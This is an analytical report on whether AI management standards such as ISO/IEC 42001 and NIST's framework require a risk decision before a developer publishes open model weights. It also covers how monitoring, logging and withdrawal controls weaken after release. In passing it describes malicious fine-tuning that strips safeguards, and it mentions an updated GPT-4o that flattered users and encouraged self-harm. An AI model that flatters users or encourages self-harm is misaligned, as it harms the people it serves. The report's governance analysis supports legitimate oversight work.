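# Releasing Open-Weight AI Models under AI Management Standards

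## What management standards ask for, and what publishing weights changes

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, IBM and OpenAI have all released such models. An AI management standard sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible for what, how staff assess risks, which records they keep, and what they do when something goes wrong. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first international standard of this kind, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. An organisation can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard's requirements.

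The standard is easiest to apply to a system that its owner keeps running and can therefore monitor, repair and eventually shut down. A developer that publishes weights can do these things only to its own copy. People therefore disagree about how much of the standard still applies after release, and whether any part of it requires the developer to record a decision beforehand that the risk is acceptable.

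### Requirements for an organisation, not for a product

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation gets its work done. ISO's *General questions about management and services standards* describes the standards for such systems as requirements and guidance for every type of organisation in every sector. Each organisation chooses its own goals. BSI, the British standards body, tells prospective customers that these standards help them build internal systems to reach their goals, "whatever they are".

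If a bolt factory is certified under ISO 9001, the quality management standard, for example, a buyer knows that it checks its bolts against a specification and acts when a batch fails. But the buyer cannot tell from the certificate how much load a bolt will bear. That figure is in the specification, which the factory or its customer wrote.

ISO/IEC 42001 lists no forbidden capabilities, sets no maximum error rate and includes no test that a model has to pass. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares the standard with American and European rules, the definition of unacceptable risk has to come instead from context, a contract or, in the EU, the law.

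ISO/IEC 42001 is a Type A standard, one of ISO's two types of management standard. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* explains that a Type A standard contains requirements, so an organisation can claim to conform to it and an auditor can check the claim. A Type B standard contains only guidance, and nobody can be certified for following one.

### The structure of ISO/IEC 42001

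The text is public in at least one national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which is identical to the international original. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, in the same order as ISO's quality and information security standards.

Clause 4, on context, requires the organisation to identify the intended purpose of its AI systems, its role towards them (such as producer, provider or customer), and who has a stake in them. The organisation then sets the scope of its management system itself, so a certificate may cover only one product family or division. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for adopting an AI policy and assigning authority.

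Clause 6, on planning, matters most for a release. It requires the organisation to set risk criteria, which separate acceptable from unacceptable risk, and to design processes for assessing and treating risks and for judging how its AI systems affect people and societies. Clause 7, on support, covers money, competent staff, communication and document control. Under clause 8, the organisation carries out its plans and repeats its assessments at set intervals or when something significant changes. Clause 9 requires it to measure how the management system performs, audit itself, and report the results to top management. Under clause 10, it must correct any failure to meet a requirement and examine the causes.

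Annex A supports the clauses with a list of 38 controls under nine headings: policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the AI system life cycle, data, information for outsiders, responsible use and relations with third parties. The life cycle group is the largest, with nine controls that range from written objectives to event logs of a system in use. Annex B gives guidance on carrying out each control.

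An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It first decides how to treat the risks it has found and which controls that treatment needs. It then checks its list against Annex A to make sure it has missed nothing necessary, and adds its own controls where the annex falls short. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the chosen controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It may, for example, exclude a control because its own risk assessment did not find it necessary. The guidance in Annex B is even less binding, since an organisation may modify it and need not explain any departures in the Statement.

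Two certified developers can therefore run quite different sets of controls. For example, a company that publishes weights but runs no service might argue that a control on event logs does not apply to it, and its auditor would have to judge that argument. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an introduction for privacy professionals, Davies calls the standard "light on detail" and warns that organisations wanting an all-in-one template will not find one in it.

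Two companion documents supply some of that detail. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, including how an organisation might decide how much risk it is willing to take, and of what type. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, with a separate profile for generative AI. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (2026) describes the framework and profile as a technical taxonomy for measuring particular risks, such as invented answers, leaked secrets and vulnerability to attack.

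### What an auditor certifies

Certification is voluntary. DEKRA, which sells certification, describes the usual process in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification for AI Management Systems*. Auditors assess on site how the management system works in practice, write a report, and issue a certificate valid for up to three years. Two surveillance audits follow before the cycle repeats.

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which adds AI-specific requirements to the general ones for certification bodies. One requirement bars certifiers from selling advice on AI management systems, according to NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a form that India's accreditation board uses. This rule guards against auditors assessing their own work, but it does not widen what they examine.

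*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that a certificate attests that an organisation has a documented and audited process for finding and treating AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. Certifying a system is a separate process under a separate standard. A draft text from the Bureau of Indian Standards describes a "joint certification" that would combine the two, and a drafting note reports that some specialists consider the combination the strongest basis for trust.

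Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the audit firm Schellman certified the management system behind IBM's Granite language models. The process took under three months and found no failures to meet a requirement. IBM publishes Granite under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and counts more than 30 million downloads, so at least one accredited auditor considers open release compatible with the standard. But anyone outside IBM who retrains a downloaded Granite model is working outside the management system that Schellman audited.

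### Open weights, open source and hosted services

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the file containing them and a suitable computer can run the model. In a hosted service, the developer keeps the file. Users reach the model through a website or a programming interface, and every request passes through machines the developer controls.

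Downloadable models are usually not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few restrictions on using or changing it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most downloadable models come without their training code and data, and that some carry restrictive licences, citing Meta's Llama models as an example. The report orders the release options from least to most open: no outside access, hosted access, hosted access with customisation, downloadable weights, and weights, data and code with no restrictions on use.

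A developer's control over a model after release depends on whether others can download the weights or only use a hosted version. Keeping the training data secret gives the developer no control over downloaded copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese AI developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, therefore treats a release of weights alone as open.

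Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes. Someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which is called malicious fine-tuning. Either way, the result is a new model, called a derivative, which its maker can publish in turn. Fine-tuning is also possible without open weights, because some hosts sell it as a service, and researchers have used such services to break safeguards. But a host runs the training on its own machines and can stop offering the service.

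The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Hedlin adds that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

### The controls a developer gives up

Five controls separate a hosted model from a published one.

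| Control | Hosted service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| See use | The developer can log requests and look for patterns of abuse. | Copies run on other people's machines and send nothing back. |
| Filter requests | Separate software can block harmful requests and answers. | The developer can supply filters, and whoever runs the model can switch them off. |
| Close accounts | The developer can check who its customers are and cut off those who break the rules. | Users need no account. |
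| Force an update | A fix reaches every user at once. | The developer can publish a new version, and users decide whether to install it. |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can restore an earlier version or end the service. | Existing copies go on working. |

The contrast is clearest with withdrawal, because companies that host their own models have used it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. OpenAI went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from the platform Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

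*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a later and more drastic case. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. If Anthropic had published the weights a month earlier, neither it nor the department could have disabled the copies people had downloaded.

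Filters fail because they are separate programs placed in front of the model, and a person who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. This safeguard is part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models exist in versions fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken the safeguards by accident.

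The contrast between hosted and open-weight models has limits. People trick hosted models into harmful answers too, and a host sees users' requests but may not learn how the replies are used. Hugging Face or GitHub can take down a published model, which deters casual users, though determined ones will find another copy. Running or fine-tuning the largest open-weight models also takes expensive hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. A developer that publishes a model's weights but also hosts it keeps all five controls over the hosted version, because the loss of control, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts it, applies copy by copy.

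A developer can host a model for a year before publishing its weights, but once they are published it cannot go back to offering only hosted access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives this as the reason that everything a developer does before release matters more.

### Four tests of a release decision

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of practice in the EU, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. Tse and colleagues judge that many existing risk procedures assume the developer can still restrict access, monitor use or reverse a release. A clause or company policy may therefore be strict and well audited but irrelevant to an open release. Whether it amounts to a release decision, meaning a recorded decision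 that someone with authority to refuse makes before the weights are published, depends on four questions.

A measure can change what is released, or who gets the weights, only if it takes effect before publication. One that begins on release day may still be useful for warning users or informing the developer's next model.

*Does testing cover the ways others can modify the weights?* Developers naturally test a model with its refusals and filters in place, but malicious users don't have to keep them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore calls for testing beyond the established methods for closed models, because bad actors can fine-tune a published model to strip its protections. Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, good behaviour at launch is weak evidence of how a modified version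 will behave.

*Is the limit fixed in advance?* ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation choose its own risk criteria, including strict ones. If managers set the limit after seeing the test results, they can place it just above whatever the model scored. Setting it beforehand avoids this, and a dated, written limit gives an auditor something to check. Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to set a lower limit than a host would, because they can't rely on later controls to reduce some of the risk, as a host can.

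A release procedure that ends in publication whatever the findings only creates a record, so refusal has to be a real possible outcome. Someone has to have the authority to refuse, and the procedure has to allow the weights to stay unpublished, whether for a month, permanently, or while the developer offers the model only as a hosted service. Past refusals or postponements are the best evidence that the procedure allows this.

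A measure can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose that a week before launch, a developer checks whether its finished model can help with cyberattacks, then publishes the scores with the weights. The check came before publication, but if nobody fine-tuned the model before the check, the scores apply only to the unmodified model. And if no score would have delayed the launch, the company never decided whether the risk was acceptable.

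## The view that existing standards already require a risk decision before release

A developer that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 has to decide which risks it will tolerate, assess its AI systems against that limit, and have a manager accept whatever risk remains. On one view, this already amounts to a release decision, so a certified developer that publishes weights without one has broken the standard, and auditors need only enforce the existing clauses. The standard's text supports this view fairly well, even though it never mentions open weights. But the clause that requires a manager's approval sets no deadline, and a developer can exclude the control that does set one.

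### How the main clauses fit together

Suppose a developer has hosted a language model for a year and now wants to publish its weights. On the reading most favourable to the view, the clauses in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition take it through five steps:

1. It already has risk criteria (6.1.1).
2. Its proposal to publish is a significant change, so it carries out a new impact assessment (8.4). This has to cover what the system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse" could do to individuals, groups and societies (6.1.4).
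3. It takes the results into a new risk assessment (8.2), which works out how serious each harm would be and, where applicable, how likely. It then compares the level of risk with its criteria (6.1.2).
4. It decides how to treat the risks, selects controls and writes a treatment plan. Designated management has to approve the plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment (6.1.3).
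5. It carries out the plan, checks that the treatment works, and keeps a record of the results (8.3).

Every clause in the list is a requirement, because each uses "shall", the word ISO standards use for requirements. A developer can use the Statement of Applicability to leave out controls from Annex A, but not clauses. If the developer published the model with no approval on file, an auditor could record a failure to meet clause 6.1.3. Clause 10.2 would then require the developer to correct the failure, which would be too late for the published model but not for the next one.

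The approval in step 4 is the best evidence for the view, because it requires a person with authority to make a decision about residual risk. There is little point in requiring a manager's approval unless the manager can withhold it. The developer must also keep documents on the treatment process. However, the clause does not specify when the approval must be given.

### When management has to approve

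Clause 6.1.3 requires approval of a treatment plan and does not mention a release. Supporters of the view can reasonably reply that people approve plans before carrying them out, so if publication is part of the plan, the approval has to come first. But they cannot cite the placement of the planning clauses before the operating ones as support, because according to the standard's introduction, the order of the requirements does not imply the order of implementation.

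A single plan may also cover several models, because a note to clause 6.1.1 allows an organisation to determine risks for "groupings" of AI systems. A developer might therefore assess a model family in January, have a manager accept the residual risk, and publish three new models in that family by summer on the basis of that one acceptance. This would be easy to defend for three small updates to a translation model, and much harder if the third model were far better than the first at finding software vulnerabilities. But the developer itself would have to recognise this as a significant change, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not define that term.

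The two assessment clauses also differ slightly in their timing. Clause 8.2 calls for a risk assessment when significant changes "are proposed or occur", so a developer could begin the assessment after the upload and still claim to follow the text. Clause 8.4 is stricter because it calls for an impact assessment when the change is proposed. Both clauses also list planned intervals as a trigger, joined by "or", so a developer reading them literally could argue that one assessment a year is enough. An auditor may well reject this argument, but a rule meant to secure a decision before an irreversible step should not depend on how a particular auditor interprets it.

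Two other clauses deal with change. Clause 6.3, "Planning of changes", covers only changes to the management system, such as a new committee or a wider scope, so it doesn't apply to a model's release. Clause 8.1 is more relevant because it requires the organisation to control planned changes in its operations, and moving a model from a hosted service to a public download is surely one of those. But clause 8.1 relies on the criteria the organisation has set for its own processes, so it requires a check before publication only if those criteria include one.

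### Whether the clauses can lead to a refusal

Clauses 6.1.1 and 6.1.2 together ensure that a limit exists before the assessment ends, because a developer cannot compare a risk with its criteria unless it has some. But the developer also has to "maintain" its criteria, which includes revising them, and no clause forbids revising them after the test results come in. Clause 7.5.3 offers some protection by requiring organisations to control changes to the documents their management system needs, for instance by keeping track of versions. If the criteria are among those documents, an auditor can see if someone loosened them a week before launch.

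When a risk exceeds the limit, the developer must rank it for treatment, but no clause requires the developer to stop the project. Clause 6.1.3 requires the developer to select "appropriate" treatment options but does not specify which options are appropriate.

The usual list of options for treating risk comes from ISO 31000, ISO's general guidelines on risk management, which ISO/IEC 23894 adapts to AI. One option is to avoid the risk by deciding not to start or continue the activity that causes it. A note to clause 6.1.1 refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on managing AI risk, so a developer that writes "do not publish" in its treatment plan is using the standard as its drafters intended. A host can decide not to offer a model or can stop offering it later, but a developer that releases weights can avoid the risk only by not publishing them in the first place.

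The same list allows an organisation to retain a risk by informed decision, and both documents are guidance, so they give a manager good grounds to refuse a release but don't require it. It is less clear whether a manager may accept a residual risk that is unacceptable under the developer's own criteria. Clause 6.1.3 does not explicitly require the developer to compare the risk with those criteria again after treatment. A lenient auditor would accept the manager's signature, but a strict one could argue that criteria managers are free to ignore don't distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, and so fail clause 6.1.1.

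### Modified weights as foreseeable misuse

ISO/IEC 42001 contains no requirement to test modified versions of a model. The closest it comes is the phrase "foreseeable misuse" in clause 6.1.4.

The reference to foreseeable misuse gives an auditor considerable grounds to question a developer's impact assessment. Casper and colleagues found so many models with their safeguards fine-tuned away that no developer can plausibly call this unforeseeable. An impact assessment that ignored it would be incomplete, and the developer has to consider the impact assessment's results in its risk assessment. Misuse enters the risk analysis almost entirely through the impact assessment, because clause 6.1.1 ties the identification of risks to the system's domain, its intended use and the organisation's context.

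The clause requires the developer to determine the consequences of misuse, but the developer can do that without testing the model. Two paragraphs on what criminals might do with a model stripped of its safeguards could satisfy the clause, even if nobody had fine-tuned the model to find out. The assessment also has to consider the "specific technical and societal context" in which the system operates. Unlike a bank's credit-scoring tool, a model that anyone can download has thousands of such contexts, most of them unknown to the developer.

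The guidance in Annex B adds some detail. It recommends recording any reasonably foreseeable misuse (B.5.3) and analysing how people could misuse a system to harm society (B.5.5). Its examples include fake media that influence elections and unfair denial of loans or insurance, but none involves someone retraining the model. The guidance on verification helps more, since it recommends a plan to evaluate a system's components as well as the whole (B.6.2.4). A developer that followed it would test the model without the filters around it, as downloaders receive it, but would still be testing the original weights rather than a retrained version.

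### The controls on testing and deployment

Control A.6.2.5 in Annex A is the provision that looks most like a release check. It requires an organisation to document a deployment plan and make sure the system meets appropriate requirements "prior to deployment". Control A.6.2.4 also requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate the system and to specify criteria for doing so.

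The guidance goes further. B.6.2.5 recommends setting requirements, sometimes called release criteria, to meet before "release and deployment". These can include tests to pass, performance figures to reach, user trials to complete, and "management approvals and sign-offs to be obtained". B.6.1.3, on development processes, also recommends considering release criteria and the approvals needed at each stage. A developer that applied all of this to its weights would be making a genuine release decision, and would only have to add tests of modified versions.

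However, the more detailed provisions are less binding. The control uses "shall", the release criteria use "should", and the sign-offs use "can". ISO labels Annex B "normative", which usually means binding, but organisations may modify its guidance. A developer could adopt A.6.2.5, decide that its "appropriate requirements" are a finished description of the model and a licence file, and tell its auditor that it had met them.

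A developer of open-weight models could also try to exclude the control as unnecessary if no outside rule requires it, but this would be hard to justify. Clause 6.1.3 requires the developer to determine every control that its risk treatment needs, and the Statement of Applicability must, by definition, reflect all identified risks. Once the developer has identified malicious fine-tuning as a risk, it needs some measure against it, and it no longer controls most of the measures that work after release. An auditor would therefore have reason to ask what the developer does before release.

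The guidance is perhaps weakest on what happens after a failed test. If a system cannot meet its criteria, B.6.2.4 recommends that the organisation reconsider or manage the shortcomings in the intended use, the performance requirements and its way of addressing harm. It does not list withholding the system, and reconsidering the performance requirements could mean lowering them. B.6.2.2 does mention that developing a system can turn out to be unfeasible, but the reason it gives is financial.

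The table sets each provision against the four tests of a release decision.

| Provision | Force | Takes effect before publication | Covers modified weights | Limit fixed in advance | Refusal possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria (6.1.1) | Requirement | Before an assessment, with no link to release | No | Yes, but open to revision | Not by itself |
| Risk assessment (6.1.2, 8.2) | Requirement | Usually, but may follow a change | Through the impact assessment | Applies the criteria | No, it ranks risks for treatment |
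| Treatment and acceptance of residual risk (6.1.3, 8.3) | Requirement | No deadline | Only if the plan includes them | No stated ceiling | Yes, managers can withhold approval |
| Impact assessment (6.1.4, 8.4) | Requirement | Yes, for a proposed significant change | Yes, as foreseeable misuse, without a test | No | No |
| Planned changes (8.1) | Requirement | Yes | No | Only the organisation's own process criteria | Not stated |
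| Verification (A.6.2.4) | Control | Only in the guidance | Guidance covers components, not retraining | Yes | Guidance allows weaker requirements |
| Deployment (A.6.2.5) | Control | Yes, if publishing is deployment | No | "Appropriate" requirements | Yes, if the model misses them |
| Release criteria and sign-offs (B.6.2.5) | Guidance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

No row in the table passes all four tests. The view depends on reading several provisions together, because the impact assessment covers misuse, clause 6.1.3 requires a manager's approval, and A.6.2.5 sets the deadline. A conscientious developer would read them this way, but one that wanted to avoid a decision could conform to each provision separately and upload the model without ever considering them together.

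### Whether a bare model is an AI system

The clauses apply to AI systems, and a developer might object that a file of weights isn't one. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). That standard defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts or decisions for objectives that people have set. It defines a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something, such as a process or a body of data, and an AI component as a functional element of an AI system.

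On a strict reading, the weights are a component rather than an AI system, because they generate nothing until a program loads and runs them. ISO/IEC 42001 seems to follow the same distinction. Its guidance on resources lists machine learning models as tools (B.4.4), and its guidance on suppliers separates models and other components from "an entire AI system" (B.10.3).

The objection that a model on its own falls outside the standard is weak. A developer has to run the model to test it, and a running model is an AI system by any definition. Clause 6.1.4 covers the consequences of developing AI systems as well as of providing and using them, so the developer's duty to assess those consequences begins long before it uploads the weights. Developers also tend to publish weights with the code and settings needed to run them, and the whole package generates outputs as soon as someone starts it.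 The deployment guidance also mentions that organisations can deploy a model independently of its software (B.6.2.5), which suggests that the standard covers models on their own.

The distinction does affect what the developer assesses. A company might run its impact assessment on its chatbot, which is a model with a filter in front of it and a team watching for abuse. The chatbot is plainly an AI system, and the company may find its risk acceptable and then publish the model alone. The assessment's result was correct, but it covered something safer than what people can download. To avoid this, the company would have to specify in the scope of its assessment that it is assessing the published package.

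### Whether publishing is deployment

ISO/IEC 42001 does not include deployment among the 26 terms it defines. The ISO/IEC life cycle places deployment between verification and operation, which suggests that deploying a system means putting it into use somewhere. The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards text fits this reading. Its example is a system that a company builds on its own premises and deploys in the cloud. It also calls for organisations to keep event logs for the systems they deploy, which a developer cannot do for other people's copies.

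If this narrow reading is right, a hospital that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers is deploying it, but the developer that uploaded it is not. Control A.6.2.5 would then not apply to the upload. Each downloader would decide only about its own copy, and a hospital's decision not to use the model would not stop a criminal from downloading it. Nobody would be responsible for a check before the upload, the one step that affects every copy.

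The wording of B.6.2.5 partly supports this view. It sets requirements to meet before "release and deployment" and calls them "release criteria", so the drafters evidently thought that release needs a check. But listing release and deployment separately suggests they saw them as two events, and the control itself mentions only deployment, so the wording could be used to argue either side.

Open-weight release fits the word "provision" more easily than "deployment", because putting a model on a public website for anyone to take is providing it, whether or not money changes hands. The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 covers the consequences of providing AI systems. Clause 4.1 includes developers among producers, and a note adds that an organisation's role can affect how far the requirements and controls apply to it. A company might use this note to argue that it is only a producer and that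 the download platform is the provider. It would still be developing AI systems, so the impact assessment would still apply, as would the clauses on risk criteria, risk assessment and acceptance of residual risk, none of which depends on the word "deployment".

The dispute therefore matters mainly for A.6.2.5, the control with the clearest deadline. A developer can settle it by stating in its deployment plan that uploading weights counts as deployment. An auditor could then hold the developer to that statement.

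### The NIST framework's question of whether to proceed

The American framework is more direct. Manage 1.1, the first outcome in the *Manage* part of NIST's online playbook, which covers responding to risks, calls for a determination of whether the AI system achieves its purpose and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent sentence in its main clauses. According to NIST's explanation, formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits is standard practice, and AI may not be the right solution to a given problem. A developer that recorded a Manage 1.1 determination before each upload, and was prepared to withhold the model if the answer was no, would have most of what a release decision needs.

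However, NIST describes the playbook's suggestions as voluntary and invites organisations to use as many or as few as they like. Under Manage 1.1, it advises organisations in rather general terms to consider test results when deciding how to treat risks, examine trade-offs, and keep monitoring risks and benefits after deployment. The list doesn't specify who decides or what limit applies, and it doesn't mention modified versions. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

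NIST's July 2024 generative AI profile lists no actions for Manage 1.1, but its other sections include many similar ones. It suggests setting minimum thresholds and reviewing them as part of a "go/no-go" approval for deployment, and having a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. It also explicitly mentions model release. For risks within a developer's tolerance, it suggests documenting the trade-offs and the decision process, and considering different approaches to release, such as a staged one.

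The profile is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 about risks above an organisation's tolerance. Manage 1.3 lists four general responses to a serious risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting it. For a risk that exceeds the organisation's tolerance, the profile lists only the first three. Clause 6.1.3 of the ISO standard requires a manager's acceptance of the residual risk but doesn't limit how much risk the manager can accept. A draft of the framework said more directly that in the highest-risk cases development and deployment should cease until the organisation has sufficiently mitigated the risks. In comments on the draft, UC Berkeley urged NIST to keep that statement.

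A NIST table comparing the framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 lends little support to the argument that a certified developer already makes the Manage 1.1 determination under another name. The table pairs Manage 1.1 with five pieces of Annex B guidance, three on the responsible use of AI systems, one on development processes and one on verification. It pairs Manage 1.1 with none of the standard's main clauses, which leaves out the management approval in 6.1.3. The verification guidance is listed twice in a row, and the second entry may be a mistake for B.6.2.5, on deployment, which comes next in the standard. Even if so, B.6.2.5 is guidance on a control that a developer can exclude. The table does pair Manage 1.3, which includes the option of avoiding a risk, with clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.4. By NIST's comparison, then, a developer following the ISO requirements has a place to record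 a decision not to go ahead, but is never required to ask whether it should.

### The IBM Granite certificate

IBM's Granite certificate is the best available example of these clauses being applied to open-weight models. It covers the management system behind the language models, and the audit included governance policies, data practices and technical safeguards. In 2024, the auditor, Schellman, became the first certification body that the accreditation board ANAB recognised for this standard. Gauthier and Leist, who work for IBM, attribute the audit's speed and clean result to the company's mature governance.

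If Schellman could certify Granite, the objection that a bare model falls outside the standard seems weak in practice.

It also allows an inference about clause 6.1.3. The clause requires management approval, so a clean audit implies that someone at IBM had approved a treatment plan and accepted the residual risks of Granite, and that Schellman found evidence of this. The case doesn't show that anyone signed off each set of weights before IBM uploaded it, because auditors work from samples and an approval for the whole family would have satisfied the clause.

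The public account leaves out the details that would settle the matter. Gauthier and Leist do not report IBM's criteria for risk or release, which person or committee approves a release, or whether IBM has ever delayed or withheld a Granite model. They also do not discuss the Statement of Applicability, so outsiders cannot tell whether IBM adopted control A.6.2.5 or how it defines deployment. IBM has no obligation to publish any of this. Clause 6.1.3 requires an organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

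Gauthier and Leist describe several safeguards. IBM tracks the sources and licences of more than 2.7 petabytes of training data. It tests the models against real-world threats, signs them digitally so users can check where they came from, and offers separate models, Granite Guardian, that detect risky prompts and answers. The threat testing is the closest of these to a check before release, but they count it among the measures that go beyond what certification requires. They do not mention a score at which IBM would have held a model back, or say whether the testers fine-tuned the models first.

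Schellman's own advice to clients also doesn't mention approval before release. *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* (Sajewski, 2024) goes through clauses 4 to 10 for companies preparing for an audit. It covers risk criteria, an impact assessment that includes potential misuse, and control over planned changes, but it leaves out management's acceptance of residual risk, the requirement on which this view most depends. Sajewski calls it a short outline and tells readers they will need more, so these omissions are weak evidence of what Schellman's auditors look for on site. But a developer that used only this outline to prepare could build its whole management system without learning that a manager has to accept the residual risk.

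## The view that monitoring, change and retirement controls stop working after release

A manager who accepts a model's residual risk can rely only on what the developer knows at the time. Researchers may later find a new way around the model's safeguards, or criminals may find an unforeseen use for it. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with such discoveries through its provisions on monitoring, repairs, event logs, incidents, changes and corrective action. On a second view, these provisions lose most of their effect once the organisation publishes the weights, because they rely on the organisation still running the system.

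Monitoring, change and retirement controls largely stop working on copies of the model on other people's machines. This loss of control does not necessarily mean that the developer breaches the standard, because most of the provisions require plans, records and reviews, which it can still produce.

### What the provisions assume

Parts of ISO/IEC 42001 seem to assume that the organisation responsible for a system also runs it. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, Annex C describes maintainability as the organisation's ability to handle modifications that correct defects or meet new requirements. The guidance on operation refers repeatedly to production data, the data a system processes in real use. Whoever runs a downloaded copy holds that data and decides on modifications. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls the publisher's usage policy "a document, not a control" and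 advises organisations that download models to manage patches themselves.

### Monitoring, repairs, updates and support

Control A.6.2.6 requires an organisation to "define and document" what its AI system needs for ongoing operation. At a minimum, this should include performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Only the defining and documenting are binding, because the word "should" makes the four activities a recommendation. Clause 9.1 also leaves the organisation to determine what it needs to monitor.

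After release, a publisher can still retest its own copy of the model whenever a new attack appears, publish a corrected version with notes on what has changed, and answer questions in a public forum. It is also still the party best able to diagnose many faults, because it has the training data and the records of how it built the model.

If the developer also hosts the model, it can measure that copy's error rate on real requests and detect drift, a gradual change in the inputs that makes a model less accurate. For example, a fraud detector trained in 2024 will receive scams in 2026 that were not in its training data. But the developer can't tell how well other people's copies are performing or install repairs on them.

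The guidance also recommends considering whether it is appropriate for people to use a system in ways its designers did not anticipate, which requires the developer to learn about those uses. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025), a UC Berkeley guide to applying NIST's framework to large models, suggests learning from what downstream users and developers discover and from monitoring API misuse. A developer that publishes weights and hosts nothing has no API to monitor, so it depends on what other people report.

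### Event logs

Control A.6.2.8 requires an organisation to decide when its system should keep event logs, "at the minimum when the AI system is in use". The guidance limits this to systems that the organisation itself deploys, although the control's wording alone could cover every downloaded copy, since each is in use somewhere. The guidance suggests recording the time of each use, the data the system processed, and any outputs outside its intended range.

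A developer can collect all of this from its own hosted copy. For published weights, it can supply logging software or recommend settings, but the logs stay with whoever runs the model, if they keep any.

For some users, this is a reason to choose open weights. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on classified networks with no outside connection and no relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI could not collect logs from such a network.

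### How well monitoring works in practice

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with more than 250 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the results with a review of 87 papers. One participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". According to the papers, monitoring is harder because use is spread across many independent operators, often with no central body that could monitor it, and because reviewing what those operators do takes continuing resources.

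This evidence is limited because the passage on open-weight models is a single paragraph, and the work collects opinions rather than measuring how much a publisher can still learn about how its model is used.

Rao and colleagues' participants described problems with monitoring in general, including a lack of agreed standards, difficulty keeping logs across distributed computer systems, and costs that might lead organisations to avoid monitoring altogether. A developer that publishes weights instead of hosting the model therefore gives up a control that would have shown it only part of how people use the model.

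Some of the gap also comes from a lack of effort. One participant said people can fine-tune models to generate child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations are not monitoring for this. A publisher can't see private derivatives, but it can search public platforms for derivatives of its model and test the popular ones. It can also follow public databases of AI incidents, although participants warned that these depend heavily on news coverage.

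Participants also asked who can act when monitoring finds something. With published weights, only the people running the copies can.

### Telling users about incidents

Control A.8.4 works better after release than the controls on monitoring and logs, because it requires only a documented plan for communicating incidents to users. A publisher can post a notice on the download page and send it to anyone who has signed up for updates. A host can also write to every account holder. However, a publisher may know how many times its model has been downloaded but not who downloaded it, and people who use a derivative may not know which model it came from.

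Deciding when to announce a flaw is also harder for a publisher than for a host. A host can fix the flaw first and announce it afterwards. People who run published weights have to know about the flaw before they can protect themselves, but attackers can learn from the same public notice that unrepaired copies are vulnerable.

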